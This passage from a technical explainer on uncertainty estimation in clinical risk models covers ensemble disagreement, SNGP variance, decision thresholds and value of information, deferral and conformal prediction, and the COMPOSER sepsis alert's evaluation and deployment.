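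The control shows that both measures had mainly sorted patients by predicted risk. The study didn't test any out-of-distribution patients, so it doesn't show that the ensemble would fail on them. The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, and most probably resembled them. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty might have found few poorly supported predictions, and the AUROC would then have changed little. The paper's stronger claim, that ensembles cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar patients, had little direct support until the group tested altered records a year later.

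### Straight lines across a gap

Lindenmeyer and colleagues attribute the lack of disagreement to how networks learn. The loss depends only on predictions for the training patients. To disagree about other patients, the ensemble members would have to retain some flexibility after fitting the training data and use it in different ways, which the loss does not encourage.

Common design choices may make ensemble members more likely to agree. ReLU units produce functions made of linear pieces. Adam, a popular training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight, so even weights that rarely matter get used to fit the data. Many developers add weight decay, which penalises large weights. The researchers argue that together these choices favour the simplest function that fits, and that this function is close to a straight line across a gap in the data.

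They illustrated this with artificial data that had one input. The points formed clusters at whole numbers, with outcomes alternating between about +1 and −1. After a network had learned this zigzag, they removed some of the clusters and continued training. The network lost the bends at those places and connected the remaining clusters with nearly straight lines.

Networks that interpolate across a gap in the data with straight lines disagree little there, because the data constrain both ends of each line. Suppose every training patient has a laboratory value of about 0 or about 10, and the networks' logits have a standard deviation of 0.20 at each end, with independent errors. If each network's logit follows a straight line between the ends, the standard deviation at a value of 5 is only 0.14, because the errors from the two ends partly cancel. The networks' predictions are closest together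 in the middle of the gap, where a Gaussian process with a short length scale would be most uncertain.

Beyond the data, the lines spread apart. If they continue to a value of 20, their standard deviation there is 0.45. The rate of spread in this direction depends on small accidental differences at the edge of the data, and it might be too slow to give a useful warning.

Lindenmeyer and colleagues consider gaps the more serious medical problem. A negative blood pressure is obviously a data error, but a patient with a new combination of ordinary values looks unremarkable, and the ensemble may predict that patient's risk by interpolating between patients who are quite different.

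Even where the members diverge, their average may still continue the trend from the edge of the data. Blattmann and colleagues contrast this with a Gaussian process, which returns to its prior mean. If the average logit in the example rises from −2 at a value of 0 to 1 at a value of 10, a straight line takes it to 4 at a value of 20, which is a predicted risk of 98% in a region with no patients. A standard deviation of 0.45 in the logit hardly changes that risk, and training does not make the average return to the event rate in the population.

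### The curvature argument

Straight lines can explain why an ensemble's members disagree too little, but not why members of the prostate cancer ensemble disagreed most about risks near 0 and 100%. Blattmann and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss caused this second pattern.

When the true risk is close to 0% or 100%, large changes in the logit have little effect on the average negative log-likelihood. If the true risk is 50%, raising the logit by 1 changes the prediction to 73% and increases the average negative log-likelihood from 0.69 to 0.81. If the true risk is 1%, the same change gives a prediction of 2.7%, and the average rises only from 0.056 to 0.063. Training therefore constrains the logit much less for patients at 1% risk, and the logits from separately trained networks can differ more.

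The Laplace approximation makes this precise. It sets the variance to the inverse of the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. For a yes-or-no outcome, the curvature with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), so if we ignore any effect of regularisation,

Var(z) ∝ 1 / (p(1 − p))

The right-hand side is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01. With the same number of similar patients in the training data, the variance of the logit should therefore be about 25 times higher at a risk of 1% than at 50%.

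This mixes noise with ignorance, because p(1 − p) is also the variance of the outcome, which is aleatoric. With n similar patients, the variance of the logit is roughly 1 / (n p(1 − p)). That gives 0.04 both for 100 patients with a 50% risk and for 2,500 patients with a 1% risk. Someone who read the variance as a measure of how much data the model had would think the two groups were equally well represented.

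As with SNGP, the higher variance is reasonable because the log-odds of a rare event are hard to estimate, but it doesn't indicate that the patient is unfamiliar.

### Testing the explanations

Lindenmeyer and colleagues call their argument a heuristic proof, and Blattmann and colleagues offer the curvature argument as a hypothesis. Neither group derived a result for the networks it trained. Transformers are not piecewise linear, even with ReLU units, because attention multiplies together values that depend on the input. The example with removed clusters shows how one network fills a gap, but doesn't measure disagreement across an ensemble. It also has a single input, so "between" has an obvious meaning, but the word is much harder to define for 17 kinds of measurement over 48 hours.

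The models also had similar designs. The 33 transformers had one to three layers, and the team chose them from a single parameter search because they had the highest AUROC. That selection may have favoured networks that had learned similar functions. The members of the prostate cancer ensemble all had the same design.

Curvature alone can't explain the contrast between the methods. SNGP's variance formula contains the same factor, p(1 − p), yet its uncertainty in the Leipzig tests hardly depended on noise. One difference is that SNGP has an explicit prior, which limits how large the variance can get. In the earlier example of 100 patients at a risk of 1%, the variance was 0.50, but without the prior it would have been 1.01.

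A formula in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Anchit Jain and Stephen Bates, allows another check. If the predicted risks for a patient vary only a little, the mutual information is approximately

MI ≈ Var(p) / (2p(1 − p))

A small change in the logit changes the risk by p(1 − p) times as much, so Var(p) ≈ p²(1 − p)² Var(z). Substituting this gives

MI ≈ ½ p(1 − p) Var(z)

If Var(z) were proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), the two factors would cancel, and mutual information would not depend on the predicted risk. In the 33 transformers, however, mutual information fell as the predicted risk approached 0 or 100%. The logits therefore spread out at the extremes, but less than the curvature argument predicts. The check also casts doubt on a claim by Blattmann and colleagues that measures based on probabilities would not solve the problem. If their formula held exactly, mutual information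 would remove the distortion they describe.

Jain and Bates defend ensembles more generally. They prove that a bootstrap estimate of mutual information approaches the Bayesian value as the amount of data grows. In their experiments, random differences in training, which ordinary ensembles capture, contributed more to this estimate than differences in the data. Miller and Blume's simulations of patients suggested the opposite, so the larger contributor seems to vary between tasks. The proof also assumes that the model has the correct form, but that form is unknown in a gap between two groups of patients.

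Researchers disagree about how similar the members of an ensemble usually are. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, separately trained networks are highly diverse, while Monte Carlo dropout stays close to a single solution. But *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that the graph networks in an ensemble, which process data about connected items, had different weights but had learned nearly the same function. When the test data shifted and errors grew, using an ensemble improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3%. The paper describes this similarity as a sharp departure from other kinds of deep learning, where researchers had seen it mainly in very large networks or ensembles.

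Both findings can be right, since an ensemble may be more diverse than dropout and still not diverse enough for an unfamiliar patient. Ensembles also detect some shifts well. In the Amsterdam tests, they identified newborns as unfamiliar, and the Leipzig ensemble for intensive care flagged nearly all records with random entries. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), about networks that replace slow engineering simulations, notes that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. It is therefore hard to predict from the method alone whether disagreement will identify unfamiliar inputs, and developers have to test this in each application.

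### Making the members differ

An anchored ensemble gives each member its own randomised prior. Before training, the software draws a random set of weights a_m for network m, called its anchor. Training then minimises

NLL + λ‖w_m − a_m‖²

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood, w_m stands for the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the pull. Ordinary weight decay pulls every network towards zero, which makes them more alike. Anchoring pulls each one towards a different point, so weights that the data barely affect can stay different.

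Ulmer and colleagues included this method in their 2020 tests. It was one of the few that got better at detecting corrupted measurements as the corruption grew. It was also noticeably better than the ordinary ensemble at recognising eICU patients after training on MIMIC-III, but not at recognising MIMIC-III patients after training on eICU. Like the other methods, it failed to detect the real patient groups left out of training, except newborns. It also predicted deaths less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.837 on MIMIC-III and 0.832 on eICU, compared with 0.847 on both for the ordinary ensemble.

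Other methods train the members together and push them apart. Early versions applied this repulsion to the weights. Blattmann and colleagues report that the members could still collapse onto similar solutions, because many different sets of weights define nearly the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same.

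Function-space repulsion instead penalises ensemble members for making similar predictions. In 2024 the Leipzig group doubted that even sophisticated ensembles would be diverse enough, but by 2025 it listed this method as promising. It has not yet compared the method with SNGP on patient data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes repulsion as an active area of research for networks that share most of their layers and differ only in their outputs.

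In practice, it is difficult to choose the patients for whom repulsion should push the members' predictions apart. With training patients, pushing the members to disagree conflicts with fitting the recorded outcomes. With artificial patients, the developer must decide what those patients look like, and the members may still agree about a kind of patient that nobody thought to include.

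## Why does the estimate often leave the output unchanged?

An uncertainty estimate changes the output only if a later step in the software uses it. Without such a step, an ensemble's members could disagree about every unfamiliar patient and the alerts would stay the same. In some cases no later step should use the estimate, because the best decision is the same however uncertain the risk is.

### From the patient's record to the alert

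Suppose a hospital's software alerts clinicians when a patient's predicted risk of death is 10% or more. A patient arrives who is unlike anyone in the training data. The model calculates a mean logit of −3 and a variance for that logit. The software converts the logit into a risk of about 5%, compares it with the threshold and issues no alert. High uncertainty can leave this result unchanged for four reasons.

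1. The variance is wrongly low. The networks in an ensemble may all extrapolate in the same way and agree about a patient they know nothing about.
2. The variance is high, but the software calculates the risk from the mean logit alone and stores the variance in a separate field.
3. The software does use the variance to calculate the risk, which rises from 5% to 7%. That is still below the threshold.
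4. The software warns that the prediction is uncertain, but nobody has decided what should happen next. Clinicians see a 5% risk and no alert, as before.

A better ensemble would fix only the wrongly low estimate. It would make no difference in a hospital whose software ignores the variance or whose staff have no plan for uncertain cases. The rise from 5% to 7% may need no fix, since giving no alert may still be the right decision.

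### What published systems do with the estimate

Three of these reasons apply in the MIMIC-III comparison. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* calculated each patient's prediction and uncertainty separately. It describes no step that combines the two, and it used the uncertainty only to sort records into familiar and unfamiliar ones.

The ensemble missed about a third of the records with swapped entries because its uncertainty for them was below the threshold. It flagged the other two thirds, but flagging them did not change their predicted risk of death or lead to any action. The paper's introduction lists three acceptable responses to a prediction without evidence: clinicians can disregard it, or the software can either make the uncertainty clear in the prediction or withhold it. The experiment ends before any of these, which is reasonable for a study of detection but leaves open whether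 SNGP's better detection would change any decisions.

In the prostate cancer study, Blattmann and colleagues kept the two numbers apart on purpose. They propose showing clinicians an uncertainty score next to the risk, either as a number or as a traffic light. They describe three typical combinations:

- If the risk is close to 0 or 100% and the uncertainty is low, clinicians and patients can use the prediction directly.
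- If the risk is close to the average for all patients and the uncertainty is high, the man is outside the model's experience. Clinicians should then rely on their own judgement or collect more data.
- If the risk is close to the average and the uncertainty is low, many similar men had mixed outcomes, and further review would add little.

The uncertainty score would give clinicians information that the predicted risk alone does not. But the software would still report the same risk, and any change in treatment would depend on how clinicians respond to the score.

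When an ensemble averages probabilities, disagreement among its members has some effect on the prediction, even if the developers never planned a step for this. This is why patient B's predicted risk is 30% rather than the 24% that averaging the logits would give.

### Why the mean risk can be enough

Suppose a missed case costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, in whatever unit the hospital prefers, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient with risk p, the expected costs are

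treating: 1 × (1 − p)

not treating: 10 × p

Treating is cheaper when 10p > 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Now suppose p is uncertain. Patients A and B both have a mean predicted risk of 30%, but the five networks nearly agree about A and disagree widely about B. The table shows the expected costs for B if each network in turn were right.

| Predicted risk for B | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating |
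|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 3.00 |
| 45% | 0.55 | 4.50 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 6.00 |
| Average | 0.70 | 3.00 |

Only the 5% prediction favours leaving B untreated, and the other four outweigh it. The averages for patient A are also 0.70 and 3.00, so the hospital should treat both and can expect to save 2.30 on each.

The spread has no effect because both costs are straight-line functions of p. The average of 10p over any distribution is ten times the average of p, whether the distribution is narrow or wide. Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, prove this for any benefits and harms, building on a classic argument by Pauker and Kassirer. Let b be the benefit of treating someone who would have the event, and h the harm of treating someone who would not. The threshold is then

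z = h / (h + b)

and treatment has a positive expected net benefit exactly when the mean risk is above z. With b = 10 and h = 1, this gives 1/11 again.

An unchanged output is therefore sometimes correct. If a system can only recommend treating or not treating, and it recommends treatment for both A and B, giving the same output despite the difference in their uncertainty is not a mistake.

The proof assumes there are only two choices. A clinician who could order a test first would have more reason to test B, since treating B is more likely to turn out to be a mistake. The proof also assumes that the hospital wants the lowest expected cost. Someone who dislikes unknown risks more than known ones might make different decisions for A and B.

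For an unfamiliar patient, the most doubtful assumption is that the mean is right. The decision can ignore uncertainty only if the mean already reflects it. Suppose five networks all continue the same trend into a region with no data and predict a risk of about 98%. Their mean is also about 98%, so the rule recommends treatment. The rule is valid, but a model that properly accounted for the missing data would have averaged over many more possibilities and produced a mean closer to its prior.

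Sadatsafavi and Riley tested how much benefit this influence brings. They drew samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 patients from the GUSTO-I heart-attack trial and fitted logistic regressions with seven predictors. They compared the usual prediction, from the single best-fitting set of coefficients, with the mean prediction over all plausible sets of coefficients. They scored both by standardised net benefit, which is the model's advantage over the better of treating everyone and treating nobody, divided by the event rate.

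With samples of 250 patients, a treatment threshold of 2% and no prior information about the coefficients, the usual prediction scored −0.019, which was worse than treating everyone. The mean scored 0.022, and matching that with the usual prediction would have taken about 520 patients. The gain shrank as the samples grew. With 1,000 patients and otherwise the same conditions, using the mean was equivalent to adding about 390 patients, and with the other priors tested, only 80 to 130.

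In simulated patients, using the mean slightly reduced the net benefit at the highest thresholds. The proof guarantees an advantage only if the prior and the model are correct, so this result doesn't contradict it. A prior that treats very large coefficients as plausible can make high predicted risks too low.

### Ranking patients by mean or by variance

If expected loss depends on the mean prediction, a system may also do better to use the mean when it chooses which predictions a doctor should check. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied this for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*. Their ensemble screens photographs of the eye and sends every positive result to a doctor, along with the most uncertain negative results, to look for missed cases. They compared ranking the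 negative results by the mean, which puts patients closest to the decision threshold first, with ranking them by the variance of the predictions.

Their theorem assumes that the networks' predictions for each image are independent draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It also assumes that α + β is the same number c for every image. The mean μ and the variance are then

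μ = α / c

variance = μ(1 − μ) / (1 + c)

Once c is fixed, the mean determines the variance, so two patients with a mean of 30% must have the same variance. This rules out patients A and B, whose spreads would require c to be about 1,050 and 4, respectively. The theorem therefore cannot apply to the patients for whom disagreement would add information beyond the mean.

According to the theorem, when one of two negative images shows more severe disease, the expected gap between their scores is larger for the mean than for the variance. The upper limit on the probability of ranking them in the wrong order is therefore lower for the mean. With infinitely many networks, both measures would give the same ranking.

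This result is weaker than it appears, because a lower limit on the probability of error does not guarantee fewer errors, and the size of the gap depends on the units. For example, multiplying every variance by 1,000 would make the variance's gap larger than the mean's without changing the order of the patients.

The conclusion is still plausible for small ensembles, because five predictions give a much better estimate of a mean than of a variance. For example, if c is 10 and two patients have true means of 20% and 30%, the expected difference in their means with five networks is 1.2 times its standard error, while the expected difference in their variances is only about 0.3 times its standard error.

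The argument can also be made more simply, without a beta distribution. The expected number of missed cases in a group is the sum of the patients' mean risks. If those means are accurate, reviewing the patients with the highest means finds the most missed cases on average, whatever the variances.

Tan and colleagues tested both rankings with ensembles of ten networks, which had two designs and varied in image size and training subset. All the networks started from weights that other developers had trained on everyday photographs, so this was not the standard method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The training data included only a fifth of the available images of early disease. The table shows the share of reviewed negatives that were missed cases, first on 30,577 test images from the collection used for training and then on Messidor-2, a separate collection of 1,748 images.

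| Target review rate | Same collection, by mean | Same collection, by variance | Messidor-2, by mean | Messidor-2, by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.3% | 37.2% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| 5% | 35.9% | 31.0% | 66.0% | 64.6% |
| 15% | 27.1% | 24.3% | 53.3% | 53.0% |

The mean did better throughout, but on Messidor-2 the difference was negligible. At a 5% target rate on the first collection, review reduced missed cases from about 2,700 to 1,918 with the mean and to 1,997 with the variance.

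The two measures mostly selected the same images. Reviewing every image selected by either measure, instead of only those selected by the mean, added 284 images, of which 57 (one in five) showed missed disease that needed referral. Among the images selected by the mean, the rate was more than one in three.

These results suggest that ignoring the variance makes little difference when looking for missed disease among ordinary patients. They don't show that the mean can identify unfamiliar patients. Tan and colleagues also tested photographs of everyday objects, most of which received higher uncertainty than the retinal images. But a much simpler filter could reject these photographs, and the study did not include any unusual groups of patients.

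### How variance can change a probability

The last step of SNGP averages the sigmoid over the logit's normal distribution, with mean m and variance v. Averages of this kind have no exact formula, but Sadatsafavi and Riley found that a simple approximation by MacKay works almost as well as precise numerical integration:

p = sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

The square root is at least 1, so the formula moves the logit towards zero and the risk towards 50%. With m = 3 and v = 10, the square root is 2.22, the adjusted logit is 1.35, and the risk falls from 95% to 79%. Numerical integration gives 80%. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) notes that some researchers replace π/8 with 3/π², which would give 82% here.

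| Variance of the logit | Risk when m = 3 | Risk when m = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 79% | 21% |
| 100 | 62% | 38% |

The adjusted logit always has the same sign as m, so no amount of variance can bring a risk of 95% below 50%. With a decision threshold of 50%, the variance can make a prediction less extreme but cannot reverse the decision. Li and colleagues used this threshold in their study of British health records. In their plain Gaussian process models, the variance affected each patient's average prediction but, apart from sampling error, could not reverse the decision.

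Medical thresholds are often much lower than 50%, so the variance can trigger an alert. A patient with a mean logit of −3 has a risk of 5% if the software ignores the variance, but the adjusted risk passes a 10% threshold once the variance exceeds about 2.2. This makes sense when missing a case does serious harm, because a patient whose risk might be 1% or 40% has a higher average risk than one whose risk is certainly 5%.

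In practice the adjustment may be small. Sadatsafavi and Riley give the example of Sam, a 61-year-old who has just had a heart attack. They fitted several models to data from 500 patients, 27 of whom had died. With no prior information about the coefficients, the best-fitting model estimated Sam's risk of death within 30 days at 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.5%, which implies a logit variance of about 0.3. Averaging raised the estimate to 3.6%, still below a threshold of 4%. With two other priors, averaging raised it from 3.6% to 4.0%, just enough to reach the threshold. The choice of prior made a bigger difference than the averaging, since a fourth prior gave 4.4% before any adjustment.

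The shift towards 50% also depends on the logit having a normal, or at least symmetric, distribution. For the man considering a prostate biopsy in Riley and colleagues' example, averaging lowered the risk from 5.1% to 4.7%, further from 50%. An ensemble's logits can also be skewed like this, so the software should average the members' risks directly instead of using MacKay's formula. For patient B, the formula gives 29% and the direct average gives 30%.

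### Does clinical SNGP use its variance?

SNGP adjusts its probabilities for the variance by design, and the version in *URL* (2023), a benchmark for uncertainty estimates, also uses the adjusted probabilities during training. The Leipzig papers on intensive care and prostate cancer do not mention this adjustment. Their software may still have applied it, so we can't tell from the papers whether the reported risks take the variance into account.

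Even if the software applied the adjustment, decisions would rarely change. In the original design by Liu and colleagues, the prior variance of the logit is 1, and data can only reduce it. The table shows that a variance of 1 raises a risk of 5% only to 7%. A patient would cross a 10% threshold only if their unadjusted risk were at least 7.0%. The variance could reach 10 only if the developer chose a much larger prior variance.

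For an unfamiliar patient, SNGP's mean logit also returns to its prior value, which can change the prediction far more than the variance does. If the mean logit goes from −3 to 0, the predicted risk goes from 5% to 50%.

### A return to 50%, or to the event rate?

The usual SNGP has a prior mean of zero, which corresponds to a risk of 50%. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* specifies this mean in its description of the method. Liu and colleagues derive the same destination from a formula that mixes two predictions:

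p = q × p_model + (1 − q) × 0.5

Here q is the probability that the patient belongs to the population that supplied the training data, and p_model is the model's ordinary prediction. If p_model is 5% and q is 80%, the mixed risk is 14%. SNGP doesn't calculate q, but the return to its prior mean has a similar effect.

A prediction of 50% leads to the same decision as preparing for the worst whenever a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, because 50% is then above the threshold for treatment. With the values above, treating an unfamiliar patient can do at most 1 unit of harm, while not treating can do 10, so a cautious hospital would treat.

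Blattmann and colleagues instead expect an unfamiliar patient's risk to be close to the event rate, which was 7% in their prostate cancer data. They measure the total strength of the evidence by how far the patient's mean logit is from −2.59, the log-odds of that rate. If a model with a prior mean of zero were applied to a man unlike any in its data, his mean logit would be close to 0. The measure would then be about 2.59, which is equivalent to evidence that multiplies the odds of dying from prostate cancer by 13, even though the data contained no evidence about him.

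The artificial dataset could not reveal this problem because its event rate was also 50%. Developers could avoid the problem by setting the prior mean to −2.59.

That setting would conflict with the variance adjustment, which always pulls the risk towards 50%, not towards the event rate. Sadatsafavi and Riley saw the effect across whole populations. In their smallest artificial samples, averaging raised the predicted number of events to about 5% above the observed number. For an unfamiliar man with a mean logit of −2.59 and a variance of 1, the adjustment raises the risk from 7% to 10%, above the 9.1% threshold.

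To get an adjusted risk of 7%, the developer would have to set the prior mean to about −3.05, and the system would then recommend no treatment for the same man.

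## How can uncertainty be made to change what a system does?

An uncertainty estimate can affect care only if the software has a rule for when to withhold an answer and the hospital has someone to take over when it does. Researchers call this handover "deferral". The oldest deferral rule uses only the predicted risk, so a hospital needs another reason to consider epistemic uncertainty.

### Chow's rule

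In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should withhold an answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and withholding an answer has a loss of d. The expected loss from answering is the probability of being wrong, so the machine should withhold its answer whenever that probability is above d. For a yes-or-no outcome and d = 0.2, this means withholding the answer when the predicted risk is between 20% and 80%. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while withholding answers at the same rate.

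Deferral trades coverage, the share of cases the software answers, against the error rate on those cases. In the earlier example of 300 patients, 100 each have correctly predicted risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. With a cut-off of 50%, answering every case gives about 70 errors, or 23%. If the software defers the middle group, its coverage falls to 67% and its error rate to 10%. The 100 deferred patients still need a decision, and the lower error rate doesn't measure how good those decisions will be.

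The rule also works with unequal costs. Suppose again that a missed case costs 10 and a false alarm 1, and that a doctor who is always right can review a patient at a cost of r. For a patient with risk p, review costs least when r is smaller than both 10p and 1 − p. A review that costs 0.30 is therefore worthwhile for risks between 3% and 70%. At a cost of 0.80, the range shrinks to between 8% and 20%, and at costs above 0.91, review is never worthwhile.

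Chow's rule makes the same decision for patients A and B, because both have a mean predicted risk of 30%. It defers both if the loss assigned to a review is 0.30 and neither if it is 0.80. This is reasonable if the reviewing doctor always finds the right answer, because a review is then equally useful for both patients.

### What is it worth to know more?

Few reviewers can find out whether a patient will have the event. A specialist may only have a better idea of the risk, for example because she has treated many similar patients. To decide whether her opinion is worth asking for, a hospital can calculate the value of information, which is the expected reduction in cost from learning something before deciding:

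value = min E[cost] − E[min cost]

Here E is the average over the possible risks, and min is the lower of the costs of treating and not treating. In min E[cost], the hospital must make one decision for all the possible risks, whereas in E[min cost] it learns the true risk before deciding.

For patient B, treating costs 0.70 on average and is the best choice without further information. Now suppose a specialist could say which of the five networks is right. If it is the one that predicts 5%, the hospital would leave B untreated, at an expected cost of 0.50. For the other four it would still treat. The average cost is then

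(0.50 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.61

so the information saves 0.09. For patient A, all five networks predict risks well above the threshold of 9.1%. The hospital would treat A whichever network was right, so the information saves nothing.

The amount of disagreement predicts the saving poorly, as the same calculation for two more patients shows. Patient C is the earlier patient whose predicted risks range from 0.1% to 2% and whose logits vary widely. Patient D is a new patient with predicted risks of 6%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%.

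| Patient | Average risk | Standard deviation (points) | Saving from learning the right risk | Saving from learning the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1.4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 30% | 20.7 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.8% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.08 |
| D | 9.2% | 2.6 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

The networks disagree much less about D than about B, but learning the true risk is worth more for D because its predictions fall just above and just below the threshold. Disagreement matters only if it could change the decision. A hospital that sends the patients with the largest spread to a specialist would therefore make the mistake of sending B before D.

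The last column gives the value of a test that reveals the outcome itself. This value is the same for A and B, which is why Chow's rule doesn't distinguish between them. A hospital's response to uncertainty should therefore depend on what the next step can reveal. A definitive scan would help A as much as B, but a specialist who can only estimate the risk more accurately would help only B.

A similar calculation works for a Gaussian process, which gives a continuous range of risks instead of five. For the patient with a mean logit of −3 and a variance of 1, the risk rose from 5% to 7% and still triggered no alert. Not treating has the lower expected loss, but there is about a 24% chance that the true risk is above the threshold. Learning the true risk would reduce the expected loss by about 0.19, twice as much as for B. This is a reason for the system to request a review even though the variance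 isn't enough to trigger an alert.

These savings are optimistic because they assume that one of the five networks is exactly right, that each is equally likely to be the right one, and that the specialist can identify it without error, delay or expense. An ordinary review would save less than 0.09 for patient B, so it would be worthwhile only if it involved very little delay and expense. The calculation also assumes that the uncertainty estimate is sound. If all five networks extrapolate to 98% for a patient unlike any in the data, the calculated saving is zero, although this may be the patient for whom a second opinion would help most.

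### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Zhang and colleagues used on lung cancer slides, bases deferral on an error rate that the developer chooses. This rate is how often the set of possible answers may leave out the correct one, for example 10% of the time for a yes-or-no outcome.

1. Set aside 99 patients with known outcomes whom the model has not learned from.
2. Score each of them by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A high score means a surprising outcome.
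3. Find the 90th smallest score and call it q.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be q or less.

If q is 0.75, the prediction set includes "event" for any predicted risk of at least 25%, and "no event" for any risk of at most 75%. A patient with a predicted risk of 5% gets only "no event". A patient at 30% gets both, so the result is inconclusive and the system can defer the case. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* (2024) describes a similar model, built on data from 16,746 intensive care patients with sepsis. The model flags a patient for review by a clinician when its prediction set includes both survival and death.

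The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 patients, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and when it is, the set contains the true outcome. The guarantee still holds for a poor model because more of the sets contain both answers.

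However, the 90% is an average over all patients. As with calibration, the sets could be wrong for every patient with a rare condition and still be right for 90% of patients overall. The problem is worse when the event being predicted is rare. If 5% of patients have the event, a model that predicts "no event" for everyone is right 95% of the time. Developers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for patients with and without the event.

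The guarantee no longer holds when the patient population changes, because the new scores don't come from the same population as the old ones. If a quarter of the patients at a new hospital have a condition for which the sets omit the correct answer 40% of the time, and the error rate for the rest is still 10%, the overall error rate is 17.5%. The software would keep reporting 10% until someone compared its answers with the outcomes.

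Conformal prediction also fails to distinguish patient A from patient B if its scores use only the predicted risk, because both patients get the same prediction set. To detect an unfamiliar patient, the software has to compare that patient with earlier ones.

### A sepsis model that can answer "indeterminate"

COMPOSER, a model developed at the University of California San Diego, makes this comparison before it predicts. Every hour, it estimates whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next 4 to 48 hours. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues trained and tested it on records of 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units in two US health systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

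The model's inputs include 34 vital signs and laboratory values, many of them hours old. An input layer multiplies each standardised value by a weight that falls with its age δ in hours:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Training fits α separately for each input. With α = 1, a new measurement has full weight, a day-old one has 54% and a three-day-old one has 9%. As the weight falls, the value moves towards zero, which is the average for all patients. A small network then compresses the inputs into 40 numbers.

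Next, the software compares those 40 numbers with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each set, it adds up the new patient's similarity to every example, then calculates the share of examples that fit the set no better than the new patient does. If this share is 5% or less for both sets, the software returns "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. Otherwise, another network calculates the risk of sepsis.

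This is a test for outliers, and it doesn't give the usual conformal guarantee about the outcome. If the stored examples were a random sample of patients, the software would reject about 5% of similar patients from each set. But Shashikumar and colleagues chose the examples to improve the predictions, taking into account how many values were missing and how wrong the model had been, and the actual rejection rates were higher. In intensive care, the software returned "indeterminate" for 25% to 28% of hourly readings without sepsis and 12% to 14% of those with sepsis. In emergency departments, the figures were 14% to 16% and 7% to 10%.

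The test is also vulnerable to feature collapse, since the 40 numbers may leave out whatever makes a patient unusual. The similarity measure compares only the proportions among these numbers, so doubling all of them would not change the result.

In a typical group of patients, the test rejected every relevant reading for only 1.1% of those with sepsis, so few septic patients went completely unnoticed because of it. The hourly schedule helps because the system reassesses an indeterminate patient an hour later, usually with more data.

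The benefit is harder to judge. In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, 85% fewer than the 0.296 produced by an ordinary neural network. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the "indeterminate" label with reductions of 77% to 85%. But the ordinary network also lacked the layer that discounts old measurements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. The share of alarms that were correct was only slightly higher with COMPOSER, at 24.3% compared with 23.0%. If both models had raised the same number of correct alarms, removing 85% of the false ones would have increased that share to about 67%. Shashikumar and colleagues don't explain why the increase was so small.

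Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have no obvious reason to treat a patient labelled indeterminate differently from one at low risk, since no alarm sounds for either. They suggest splitting the indeterminate cases into types with different responses, such as ordering more laboratory tests when too many values are missing. They also suggest tracking the weekly rate of indeterminate answers and updating the model if it rises, for instance by fine-tuning (continuing the training on local patients). However, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared ways of adapting sepsis models to new hospitals, using 216,536 intensive care stays, and found that fine-tuning consistently underperformed.

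### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, on 7 December 2022. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* reports that the hospital had first run the model for nine months without showing staff the results, so that the team could find and correct mistakes. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe what happened after the departments began using the model.

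When a patient's score passed the threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for the prediction. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor for more than half of the alerts and dismissed 5.9% without an answer.

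Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the alert was launched with 1,152 from the five months after. They used the earlier period to forecast what would have happened without the alert, adjusting for factors such as season, age, severity of illness and COVID-19.

| Outcome | Before | Forecast without the alert | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
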